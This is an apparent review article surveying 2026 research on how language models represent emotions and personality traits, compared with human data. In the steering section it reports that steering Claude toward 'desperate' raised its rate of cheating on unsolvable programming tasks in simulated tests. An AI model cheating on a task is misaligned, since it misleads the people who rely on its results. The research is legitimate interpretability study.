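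Two other studies from 2026 point to differences that tests with concrete objects would miss. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) compares three kinds of link between words: free association, shared definition and category membership. In people, these links form three distinct networks, and the category network is very sparse. In the language models, the category network is much denser and harder to tell apart from the free association network. Such a model might connect "dog" with "animal" in much the same way as it connects "dog" with "lead".

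The other study, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), covers abstract concepts. When models listed what these concepts involve, they gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. The researchers also compared which kinds of property went with which concepts. The best model's pattern correlated with the human pattern at about 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of about 0.97. Models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so a structure shared by many models is not necessarily the human one.

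## Are emotions arranged in models as they are in people, and does the arrangement matter?

Tests of concepts such as hammers and robins can show how a model arranges them, but not whether the arrangement affects what the model does. Researchers can study both questions with emotions, because psychologists have a well-known map of human emotions, and because frightened or angry people act differently from calm ones. Several research groups have found that language models separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions much as people do. The second dimension of the human map, from calm to excited, is harder to find in models, and whether it appears depends on details of the method. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the activations along an emotion's direction also changes the model's choices and behavior.

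### Valence and arousal

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, serenity pleasant and low, terror unpleasant and high, and gloom unpleasant and low. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions around these two axes in a circle he called the circumplex. Choi and Weber note in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) that psychologists increasingly draw a V instead of a circle. Neutral states are at the bottom of the V because very pleasant and very unpleasant states both tend to be arousing.

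Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that Russell used the two axes to describe "core affect", a continuous background state that becomes an emotion when the person attributes it to a cause and names it. The axes are not meant to be a full account of emotion. Anger and fear, for example, are different emotions, although both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

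The human data also come from ratings of words. The largest study of a language model uses as its benchmark the ratings of 151 emotion terms by 300 people that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. Other studies use more recent word ratings. A model can match how people rate the word "afraid" without matching how fear works in people.

### From stories to directions

The largest study is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a student whose scholarship application fails. For each word and topic, they had Claude write 12 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 205,200 in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through actions,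 body language, dialogue and circumstances.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged the results across all the stories for each emotion. Finally, they subtracted the average across all emotions from each of the 171 emotion averages, which removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction.

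Some differences between the averages might still have nothing to do with emotion. Sad stories might have longer sentences, for example. The researchers therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components that explained half of the variance there. They removed these from every emotion's direction v using

v′ = v − Σ (v·p)p

where each p is one of the neutral components, scaled to length 1. Here are both steps with invented activations of only two entries, for a case in which neutral texts vary only in the second entry.

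| | Average activation | Minus the overall average (3, 6) | Neutral component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | (6, 9) | (3, 3) | (3, 0) |
| sad | (2, 7) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| angry | (1, 2) | (−2, −4) | (−2, 0) |

Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Joyful and sad have a similarity of 0 after the first step, as if they were unrelated, and −1 after the second. The cleaning step can therefore change which emotions look alike, although Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without it.

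They also checked that the directions respond to meaning and not only to emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports having taken Tylenol, and only the dose changes between prompts. Activation along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became dangerous.

The directions are less reliable at picking out single words. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found the token with the highest activation along each direction in 47,274 ordinary documents. For 90 of the 171 emotions, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, but there were exceptions, such as a patent for a combustion engine that ranked among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

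### The layout of 171 emotions

In Claude, the directions for fear and anxiety are close together, and those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. Sofroniew and colleagues used k-means to divide the 171 directions into ten clusters, which were easy to interpret. One held joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. The exact boundaries probably don't mean much. Hollowell found that about a third of the assignments in Gemma changed when k-means started from different random positions, though the cores of the joy, anger and fear clusters stayed together.

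Principal component analysis gave a result closer to the human map. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and ran from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones. (Some of the paper's figures give 27% and 14%.) For the 45 emotions that Russell and Mehrabian also covered, positions on the first component correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of arousal.

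These correlations are strong, but the two components together explain only 41% of the variance, so most of what distinguishes one emotion from another in Claude lies outside them. A match with people on these two dimensions therefore leaves most of the arrangement untested. In people, too, valence and arousal aren't enough to tell anger from fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the geometry particularly surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, might show similar structure if applied to the stories or even to the emotion words. They treated the result as a sanity check on their directions.

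Hollowell later tested a version of this expectation by averaging Gemma's input vectors for the words of each story, before any layer had processed them. Valence already correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 about two-thirds of the way through the model. Arousal correlated at only 0.18, compared with 0.67. So a good part of the valence axis comes from which words appear in the stories, and it is unclear how much of such a structure belongs to the model. The arousal axis depends much more on how the model processes those words.

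### Do other models have the same map?

Other models have the valence axis too. Hollowell's replication with Gemma is the closest to the original study, using the same 171 words, the same prompts and 205,200 new stories by Claude. Gemma's first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, almost the same as Claude's. The Gemma model was a base model, so its map cannot come from training as an assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the emotion directions are inherited from pretraining. But Sofroniew and colleagues had not extracted directions from Claude's base model. They had applied the finished model's directions to it, assuming that these kept their meaning. Hollowell extracted directions from a base model, though one from a different family.

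In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and had each process stories written by both. Sun and colleagues used online comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The table gives the correlations of model components with ratings of valence and arousal. A range means that the result depended on which model wrote the stories.

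| Model | Emotions | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base (Hollowell) | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 171 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.17–0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 171 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.21–0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Sun and colleagues) | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The last three rows give results from the best layer, which raises them slightly, and Sun and colleagues used the model's own ratings of the emotion words, though human ratings gave similar results in their later analyses. The differences in valence may also be partly due to chance. Hollowell had only 45 emotions to compare, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemma's 0.72 is wide, running from 0.54 to 0.85, and includes Claude's 0.81.

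The studies seem to disagree about arousal. Sun and colleagues concluded that no single component captures it well, but Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 between arousal and Gemma's second component. To find out why, Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions. In two out of three sets, arousal moved off the second component, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The components depend on which emotions are on the list, and Gemma's second and third account for similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%), so a different list can easily rotate one into the other. Even with all 171 emotions, arousal settled on the second component only from layer 27 of 46 onwards. Hollowell therefore does not count the arousal axis as replicated, even though the 0.67 correlation is almost identical to Claude's.

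Information about arousal is present even when no single component isolates it. Sun and colleagues combined several components in a regression, which raised the correlation to 0.87 for arousal and 0.97 for valence. But a regression with several adjustable weights can fit 27 points fairly easily. In a harder test on 44,728 English words that people had rated, the same axes reached 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. This may be partly because it is hard to tell from a single word how worked up someone is. Both of the models van der Ben and colleagues tested showed a clearer arousal axis on stories Gemma had written, which suggests that the text also matters.

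Choi and Weber instead measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could tell their activations apart. They then drew a two-dimensional map from these distances and compared it with human ratings for 17 emotions. The map matched the ratings better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, and it had the V shape. In Gemma, however, the variance was spread over about 17 dimensions, close to the maximum for the 20 emotions they analysed, so a two-dimensional map like the human one described only a small part of the arrangement.

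Earlier evidence is consistent with these studies. Choi and Weber describe research by Zhao and colleagues, first posted in 2024, that used models' output probabilities instead of activations. The models sorted emotions into a hierarchy resembling a standard psychological scheme, and larger models had more complex hierarchies.

Such comparisons can depend heavily on the procedure used. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) applied one fixed procedure to 21 emotions and found that the similarity matrices of five model families correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92. But when Jeong changed choices such as the number of prompts and the position at which to read the activation, two matrices from the same model could correlate at only 0.02 to 0.03. A failure to find the human arrangement of emotions in a model may therefore reflect the procedure more than the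 model.

### What steering changes

To test whether the emotion directions affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured which activities Claude prefers. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, a total of 4,032 questions, and recorded which answer, "A" or "B", it gave the higher probability. From these choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, a rating used in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374 and the fraud scored 583.

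Activation along the emotion directions while the model read about an activity correlated with these scores, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The researchers then steered with an emotion's direction while the model read half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win 77% of them after a rise of 212 points, and 15% after a fall of 303. These effects are large, but the fraud is 1,882 points below being trusted, so steering of this size would not make it attractive.

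The researchers repeated this with 35 emotions. The more strongly an emotion's activation had correlated with preference, the more steering with it moved the scores (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the directions affect the scores, but it is less clear that they work as emotions do in a person. The researchers added the direction while the model was reading the description of an activity, so they may have made the activity seem more pleasant without changing anything like a mood in the model. The steering was also strong, at half the average size of an activation.

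In their other tests, they steered the model throughout a task and with much less force, which is closer to a mood. In simulated situations where the model could misbehave, for example by cheating on a programming task it could not solve honestly, strengthening "desperate" or weakening "calm" raised the rate of misconduct. The opposite changes lowered it. In one of these tests, "happy" and "sad" both reduced misconduct, so valence alone cannot explain the pattern. Moderate anger increased misconduct, but extreme anger seemed to disrupt the planning that misconduct required. Most of these effects are what we would expect from the same emotions in people, which is the best evidence so far that these concepts play something like their human role.

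Steering with single emotions doesn't show whether the two axes matter in their own right. Sun and colleagues tested this by steering Llama directly along the valence and arousal axes and having separate programs score the emotional tone of its writing. Valence steering moved the text's valence by about 0.75 points in either direction on a five-point scale. Arousal steering changed the intensity of the writing but left its valence almost unchanged. Steering towards either end of the valence axis also raised arousal, as expected from the V-shaped map.

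Arousal steering also changed how often the models refused requests, but Sun and colleagues offer an explanation that is only partly about emotion. Words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", lie in a different region of the map from words typical of compliance, such as "sure". Steering may just make some words more probable than others, and the rest of the answer then follows from its opening. If so, a change in behaviour after steering is weaker evidence of a humanlike role than it seems. This explanation fits refusals better than cheating, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with "desperate" could raise the rate of cheating without leaving visible emotion in the model's writing.

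Another way to test whether a model uses its emotion directions is to remove them. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen2.5 models that had to label texts as positive or negative. A probe that saw only those directions labelled 89% to 91% of tweets correctly. Yet removing them lowered the models' accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the activations. On film reviews the extra loss was even smaller and not statistically significant. The emotion directions contain plenty of information about sentiment, but these models can also get it in other ways. The result may not hold for larger models, or for behaviour under pressure, which is not much like labelling tweets.

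### Whose emotion is it?

A person has one set of feelings at a time, whereas a model has to handle the emotions of everyone in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. They gave Claude messages whose emotional tone should differ from that of a sensible reply, such as a plan to drive all night without sleep to save money on a hotel. The directions' activations at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activations just before the reply predicted those during it much better (r = 0.87) than activations at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

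The researchers also found one set of directions for the speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets are nearly at right angles to each other, but emotions are arranged in much the same way within each. Both sets change little when the labels "Human" and "Assistant" are replaced with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers found no set specific to the assistant, which fits the idea that the assistant is one more character the model has learned to write.

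The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that their methods miss. Or the model might not need one, because it can recompute the relevant emotion from the earlier text at every token.

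Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the activations along Claude's emotion directions can change with the sentence. Claude also has no heartbeat or hormones for an emotion to act on. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns of behaviour they found "functional emotions" and state that these do not imply any subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophy paper, similarly argues that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

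## Do models hold personality traits together the way people do?

People expect certain personality traits to go together. Someone who hears that a new neighbour is kind will probably assume that the neighbour is also generous. If a model has learned the same expectations, its directions for kindness and generosity should point roughly the same way. Researchers compared a small model with people on 385 traits and found that its directions mostly line up as people's impressions would predict. The evidence that models contain the Big Five is weaker, because most studies built the five factors into their materials before looking for them. These findings concern how models represent characters and people, not how models describe themselves.

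### Ratings of 2,000 fictional characters

Geng and colleagues took their human data from an online quiz about fictional characters. Raters see a character's name, such as Hermione Granger, and place the character on a scale from 1 to 100 between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. The quiz had collected 77.4 million ratings in about 3.4 million anonymous sessions. The researchers dropped careless ratings and scales that don't describe a disposition, such as height or occupation. That left 2,000 characters and 414 scales. Of those scales, 385 also yielded a direction in the model.

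Each scale has a list of 2,000 average ratings, one per character. Two scales count as similar if their lists correlate, as when people rate the same characters as both brave and loyal. The table of these correlations is very stable. When the researchers split the sessions randomly in half and built a table from each, the two tables correlated at 0.998. But the table reflects shared impressions of fictional characters, and traits may correlate more strongly in fiction than in real people.

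To get directions from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers made it act out both ends of each scale:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten situations per scale in which people at opposite ends would behave differently, without naming the trait.
2. Qwen responded to each situation in the role of one of the five characters with the highest ratings on the scale, or one of the five with the lowest. The prompt also named the trait, so Qwen might be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning.
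3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored how clearly each response showed the trait, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.
4. They averaged Qwen's activations over the kept responses at each end and subtracted one average from the other.

Four people checked a sample of 100 responses without knowing which end Qwen was meant to act out. Of the responses that the filter kept, they assigned 79% to the intended end and 6% to the opposite end, and found 15% unclear. The directions therefore contain some noise, which would tend to lower the match with people.

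The 385 directions form 73,920 pairs, and the model's similarities for these pairs correlated with the human ones at 0.765. Random relabelling gave correlations close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so chance cannot explain the result.

### What the match depends on

Near-synonyms could inflate such a figure, because a model could get some of the pairs right just from the similar meanings of words like "kind" and "nice". Geng and colleagues therefore linked any two scales that had a correlation of 0.8 or stronger in people, positive or negative, and removed every pair of scales connected by one or more of these links. The correlation fell only to 0.708.

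This control removed 15,297 pairs. With 385 scales, that is possible only if at least one of the linked groups contained more than 80 scales. The researchers therefore also removed many comparisons between traits that nobody would call synonyms, and the match remained.

The match could also come from a single broad distinction, as it did in the earlier invented example of animals and vehicles. Geng and colleagues tested this by removing the largest principal component from every direction. The correlation was still 0.61, so the model shares more than one axis of the human arrangement.

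The character names are a more serious worry, because the researchers chose them using the same human ratings that they later compared with the model. If the kindest characters are also among the most generous, the prompts for both scales share names. The two directions will then be alike partly because of the shared names, and the same characters will also make the human correlation high. Only 877 different characters filled the 3,850 places (ten for each of 385 scales).

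The researchers repeated the whole procedure without names, and then with names but no trait words. All three versions worked for 220 of the scales.

| Prompt | Correlation with people (220 scales) | Scales with enough clear responses (of 402) |
|---|---|---|
| Character and trait | 0.775 | 385 |
| Character only | 0.707 | 310 |
| Trait only | 0.635 | 255 |

The trait-only figure of 0.635 is the safest estimate of what Qwen contributes by itself. It corresponds to about 40% of shared variance, compared with 60% for 0.775. Shared names may not explain the whole difference, because the trait-only prompts also produced less usable behaviour. Without a character to play, Qwen gave too few responses that clearly acted out the bad end of the scale on 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, which Geng and colleagues attribute to its post-training.

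Agreement also varied by trait. For each scale, the researchers correlated its row in the model's table with its row in the human one, and the median correlation was 0.80. Agreement was highest for empath–psychopath (0.92) and lowest for activist–nonpartisan (−0.14) and odd scales such as Coke–Pepsi (0.10). People tend to rate most characters near the middle of such scales, so the human ratings contain little pattern for a model to match.

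### Competence and warmth

The first principal component of Qwen's 385 directions accounted for 37% of the variance, and its strongest scales included knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and precise–vague. The second accounted for 22%, with scales such as warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly and cruel–kind. The two components are close to the two axes that Rosenberg's students produced in 1968 when they sorted traits, although neither the model nor the procedure was given information about how any two traits were related.

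The quiz's own ratings offer a closer comparison. Dodds and colleagues had analysed them in a similar way, using 464 scales, and *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the resulting dimensions. The largest (24.4%) runs from weak, lazy and stupid characters to powerful and intelligent ones. The second (20.4%) runs from virtuous and humble characters to dangerous and corrupt ones. The third (14.6%) runs from serious and predictable characters to playful and creative ones.

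Competence comes first in both the human ratings and the model. The second axes are similar, but the human one is mainly about virtue and danger, while Qwen's also includes cheerfulness (sunny–gloomy, grumpy–cheery). The playful axis differs more clearly, because it is a substantial part of how people see these characters, whereas no component of Qwen's after the second reaches 10%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one set describes ratings and the other activations, but Qwen's arrangement does look flatter than the human one.

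Other models can have a different main axis when researchers compare whole characters instead of traits. In the three models examined in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the first component of a large set of roles measured how much each role resembled the model's default assistant. Hermits, ghosts and whales were at the end farthest from the assistant. This is compatible with the finding of Geng and colleagues, because they subtracted one role-played response from another, which cancels whatever all role-playing has in common.

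### From scenarios to dialogue

If the directions represent traits rather than the style of the scenarios, they should also work on other texts. To test this, Geng and colleagues collected lines spoken by 256 characters who had not appeared in any of the prompts. They ran the lines through Qwen, averaged each character's activations and correlated the average with each of the 385 directions. They then compared each character's 385 scores with the human ratings of that character.

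The correlation was positive for 95% of the characters, with a median of 0.33. On the 195 scales that had matched people best in the earlier test, the median rose to 0.40. Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* scored 0.77 on those scales, while Little John from *Robin Hood* scored −0.51. The method picks up how a character talks, but people also judge characters by what they do. Little John's lines are blunt, so the model rated him as cold and selfish, though people who know the story see him as a warm companion. Aladdin talks cleverly, so the model rated him as studious.

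The median correlation is modest, and even that may overstate how well the directions distinguish characters. Most protagonists share some traits, so a profile of the average character would correlate positively with nearly every character's ratings. The significance test doesn't rule this out, because it shuffled traits rather than characters. A stricter test would compare each character's lines with another character's ratings and measure how far the correlation falls.

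All of these results come from one model of modest size, and none of them is a causal test.

### Predicting how real people answer

Fictional characters appear in a model's training data, often with commentary about their personalities. Ordinary people's questionnaire answers are a harder test because most of them are not in that data. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, independence, life satisfaction and loneliness. The questionnaires have 114 questions, divided into 16 subscales.

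The researchers put one student's answers to one questionnaire into the prompt and asked the model to answer the other questionnaires as that student would, one question at a time. They repeated this with each questionnaire as the starting point, for all 272 students and 14 models. These were the base and instruct (post-trained) versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models at seven sizes in total, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then computed how strongly each pair of subscales correlated in the predictions and compared these correlations with the students' own.

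Alignment is the correlation between the model's subscale correlations and the students', so it shows whether the model gets the pattern right. The slope shows whether the model's correlations are too weak or too strong overall. Qwen 14B Instruct had an alignment of 0.81 and a slope of 1.53. With that slope, two subscales that correlate at 0.30 in the students correlate at about 0.46 in the model, ignoring a small constant shift. The smallest models had slopes near 0.5, while the larger models' correlations were too strong.

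The questions' similarity in meaning explains little of the alignment. When the researchers controlled for it, using two kinds of text embedding, alignment fell by at most 0.036 in any model. In the two base models they checked, however, the model's pattern agreed with the students' less well than two random halves of the students agreed with each other.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, had found the same exaggeration in larger commercial models. They gave the models the Big Five answers of 816 people in China and had them predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlations were plotted against the human ones, the slope was 1.42, and the human correlations explained 92% of the variance in the model's. Every model they tested had a slope above 1.

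### Where the exaggeration comes from

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out noise. People tick the wrong box, misread questions and answer differently on different days, which weakens the correlations between questionnaires. The classical formula is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(αₓ · αᵧ)

where αₓ and αᵧ are the reliabilities of the two questionnaires, with 1 meaning no noise. If two traits truly correlate at 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.50 × 0.75, or about 0.37. A model that answered without noise would show the full 0.50 and appear to exaggerate by a third.

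Hsu and colleagues tested this by correcting the students' correlations for noise. If noise were the whole explanation, the slopes should have dropped to 1. For the models with at least 7 billion parameters, they stayed between 1.19 and 1.39, so the researchers concluded that some exaggeration remains. But they got those slopes by treating each questionnaire as a single scale. When they corrected all 16 subscales separately, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, which shows no exaggeration. They attribute this drop to the Big Five subscales, which have only two questions each and reliabilities as low as 0.30, causing the formula to overcorrect. That is a fair point, but even with only the nine subscales whose reliability was at least 0.70, the slopes averaged 0.94.

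We should also expect exaggeration for a simpler reason. Suppose loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −0.5, and a forecaster who knows only people's loneliness scores predicts their satisfaction from the best-fitting straight line. The predictions will correlate with loneliness at exactly −1, because they leave out all the variation in satisfaction that can't be predicted from loneliness. The models have more information than one score, but their best guesses also leave out the variation they can't predict. This would also explain why, in the study by Liu and colleagues, the models that exaggerated most were the ones that predicted individuals best. The exaggeration is therefore weak evidence that models hold a caricature of human personality, and alignment is the more informative of the two measures.

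### Instruct models and base models

Hsu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the activations. For each subscale, they gave the model a full set of 114 answers, with that subscale's answers all at the maximum or all at the minimum and the rest random. The model then answered open questions, such as how it spends a weekend. They took the difference between its average activations in the two conditions as the subscale's direction. Because the other answers are random, this method avoids the problem of shared character names.

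The table compares the two largest pairs of models. "Directions" gives the correlation between the similarities among the 16 directions and the students' correlations. "Probe" gives the match for a separate method, explained below.

| Model | Slope of predicted answers | Directions | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.00 | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 1.35 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
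| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruct | 1.53 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Qwen 7B Instruct reached 0.42, no base model exceeded 0.14, and models of up to 3 billion parameters scored near zero in both their base and instruct versions. The researchers chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates the high scores. At a fixed depth of 60%, Qwen 14B Instruct scored 0.51, compared with 0.66 at its best layer.

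These results seem to show that post-training creates the humanlike arrangement, but the method may suit instruct models better. The activations came from text that the model wrote while it was supposed to stay in character. A base model that drifted out of character would give poor trait directions even if it represented the traits well. Hollowell, by contrast, found a humanlike arrangement of emotions in a base model that only had to read stories written by Claude. Nobody seems to have tried the reading method on these trait scales.

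The probe results are also inconclusive. Hsu and colleagues trained a regression to predict the students' answers to one questionnaire from the model's activations when the answers to another questionnaire were in the prompt. The predictions reproduced the human pattern about equally well for base and instruct models. However, the activations presumably contain a record of the answers in the prompt, and the regression was trained on real students' answers. It could therefore have learned the human correlations from the students' data, using the activations for little more than the answers in the prompt.

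Across all 14 models, those with more humanlike directions also had steeper slopes (r = 0.68), but the link was strong only among the instruct models (r = 0.90, compared with 0.17 for the base models). Qwen 14B Base gave exaggerated predictions even though its directions were barely humanlike. So either a model can predict how traits go together without arranging its directions that way, or the method missed the arrangement. Exploratory steering gave mixed results, and the researchers state that they have not shown that the directions produce the predicted answers.

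### Five factors in, five factors out

An earlier study, *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024), used output probabilities instead of activations and reported finding the Big Five in language models. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, 208 personal stories and had it complete a sentence describing each story's author with a single adjective. For each story, they recorded the log-probability of each of 100 adjectives, then subtracted each adjective's average across stories, because a common word such as "introverted" is always more probable than a rare one such as "unenvious". Singular value decomposition of the resulting table gave five components that explained 74.3% of the variance, and the researchers matched each to one of the Big Five.

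The trouble is that both sides of the table came from the Big Five. GPT-4 had written the stories from prompts that set each of the five traits to high or low, in all 32 combinations. The adjectives were a list that Goldberg had compiled to mark the five factors. Suppose the model does no more than notice the five preset traits in a story and know which adjectives go with each. Then the table is approximately

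X ≈ T · Λ

where T has a row for each story with its five trait settings, and Λ has a column for each adjective with its links to the five traits. Such a table can have at most five components, whatever the structure of human personality. If GPT-4 had varied three traits, the same analysis would have found about three.

The components also mixed words from different traits. In the component that Suh and colleagues matched to extraversion, the adjective with the highest weight was "careless", ahead of "energetic". The strongest words in the openness component were "anxious" and "introverted", and "intellectual" and "deep" were on the same side as "uncreative". They matched this component to openness mainly because its sign predicted the openness setting for 80% of the stories.

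The study shows that a base model can infer an author's traits from a story that never names them. A regression trained on the adjective probabilities recovered the preset traits with 91% accuracy on average. This is good evidence that the model has learned what the adjectives mean and how people with those traits write, but not that it would divide personality into five traits on its own.

### How two axes and five factors fit together

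Finding two main axes in Qwen doesn't count against the Big Five, because a few broad axes can summarize a larger number of distinct traits. Suppose kindness and cheerfulness correlate at 0.5, diligence and knowledge also correlate at 0.5, and all other pairs correlate at 0. Principal component analysis then gives two large components, one for each pair, that each explain 37.5% of the variance. Two smaller components, at 12.5% each, separate kindness from cheerfulness and diligence from knowledge. The two large components are enough for a summary that keeps 75% of the variance, but distinguishing the traits within both pairs requires all four.

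Real data have the same mixture. In the human ratings of fictional characters, the first two dimensions cover about 45% of the variance, while the first six cover 74.6%, according to *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026). In Qwen, the first two cover 59%, but reaching 90% takes 21. The Big Five themselves are not fully independent in people. Agreeable people tend to be conscientious and emotionally stable as well, and extraverts tend to be open, so some psychologists add two broader factors above the five. (These two, called Stability and Plasticity, are not the same as warmth and competence.)

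The choice of materials also affects how many dimensions a study finds. Suh and colleagues used similar numbers of adjectives for each of the five factors, and their stories varied the five traits separately, so no two axes could dominate. The quiz is not balanced in this way, so any topic with many scales gets a large component. Geng and colleagues also reported unrotated components, whereas the Big Five come from rotated factors. It is not known whether rotating Qwen's 385 directions would produce five recognizable factors.

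### What Big Five probes and steering can show

Several studies start from the Big Five traits and look for them inside a model. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) took the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, each belonging to one of the five traits, and trained probes to identify a statement's trait from a model's activations. In all the models they tested, the probes' accuracy rose steeply in the early layers and was high by about a fifth of the way through the model.

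This cannot show that the model discovered the Big Five, because a probe will find any division for which the activations contain enough information. Probes could probably also sort the same 60 statements by whether they mention other people or whether they are flattering. Harada and Hamada also listed the five trait names in the prompt and asked the model for the right one, and models are trained on plenty of psychology text that explains those traits. Showing discovery would require a method that uses no labels, applied to traits and people chosen without the five factors in mind. Frising and Balcells did extract directions without labels, but those directions did not match the traits.

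To test whether these representations affect the output, Harada and Hamada identified the neurons that responded most selectively to each trait. They then set the neurons for a chosen trait to high values and those for the correct trait to low ones. The probe's prediction switched to the chosen trait in up to about 80% of trials. The model's own answer switched in at most about half, and it often moved to extraversion instead. Changing the answer that often required intervening on 30% of the neurons in the whole model. Intervening on a single layer changed the probe's prediction but had almost no effect on the answer.

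Frising and Balcells's steering affected Llama's choices from a list, but the effect vanished when the prompt also described an extraverted character. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports much stronger effects on written answers. A GPT model rated the extraversion of Llama 3 8B's answers at 2.7 out of 5 without steering, 4.5 with positive steering and 1.5 with negative steering. Neuroticism was harder to raise in some models, reaching only 2.0 in Ministral 8B. The effects were stronger in the later study probably partly because it added its direction at every token the model wrote, while Frising and Balcells added theirs only at the last token of the prompt.

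The same study found that three components explain 93% to 96% of the variance among its five trait directions, and presents this as evidence of a shared, low-dimensional personality space. With only five directions, this is a weak test, because three components would explain 60% of the variance even if the directions were unrelated and equal in length, or 75% if the analysis first subtracted their average.

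These results don't show whether changing one trait also changes the traits that people expect to go with it, as it should if the model uses the arrangement of directions. Harada and Hamada found that the units for different traits overlapped very little, even for agreeableness and conscientiousness, which go together in people. But they had selected units that distinguished one trait from all the others, so they were bound to miss many that serve two traits.

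Steering gives some evidence that traits move together in models. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards "nervous" also made it more careless. Carelessness rose 18% as much as nervousness, as the similarity of the two directions would suggest. The two traits also tend to go together in people. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found that shifting a single word along one scale, such as kind–cruel, also shifted it along other scales, in proportion to how closely their directions were aligned with the first.

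## Do a model's answers about itself show human personality structure?

A model's answers about itself mostly don't show human personality structure. Language models can predict fairly well how people's answers to different questionnaires correlate. But when researchers ask models to describe themselves, the models differ mainly in their answering habits, and the five factors of human personality don't appear. The factors largely appear when a capable model answers in the role of many different people. These results are compatible because a trait structure is a pattern across a group of respondents, and the group is a set of models in the first case and a set of simulated people in the second.

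### What a questionnaire has to show

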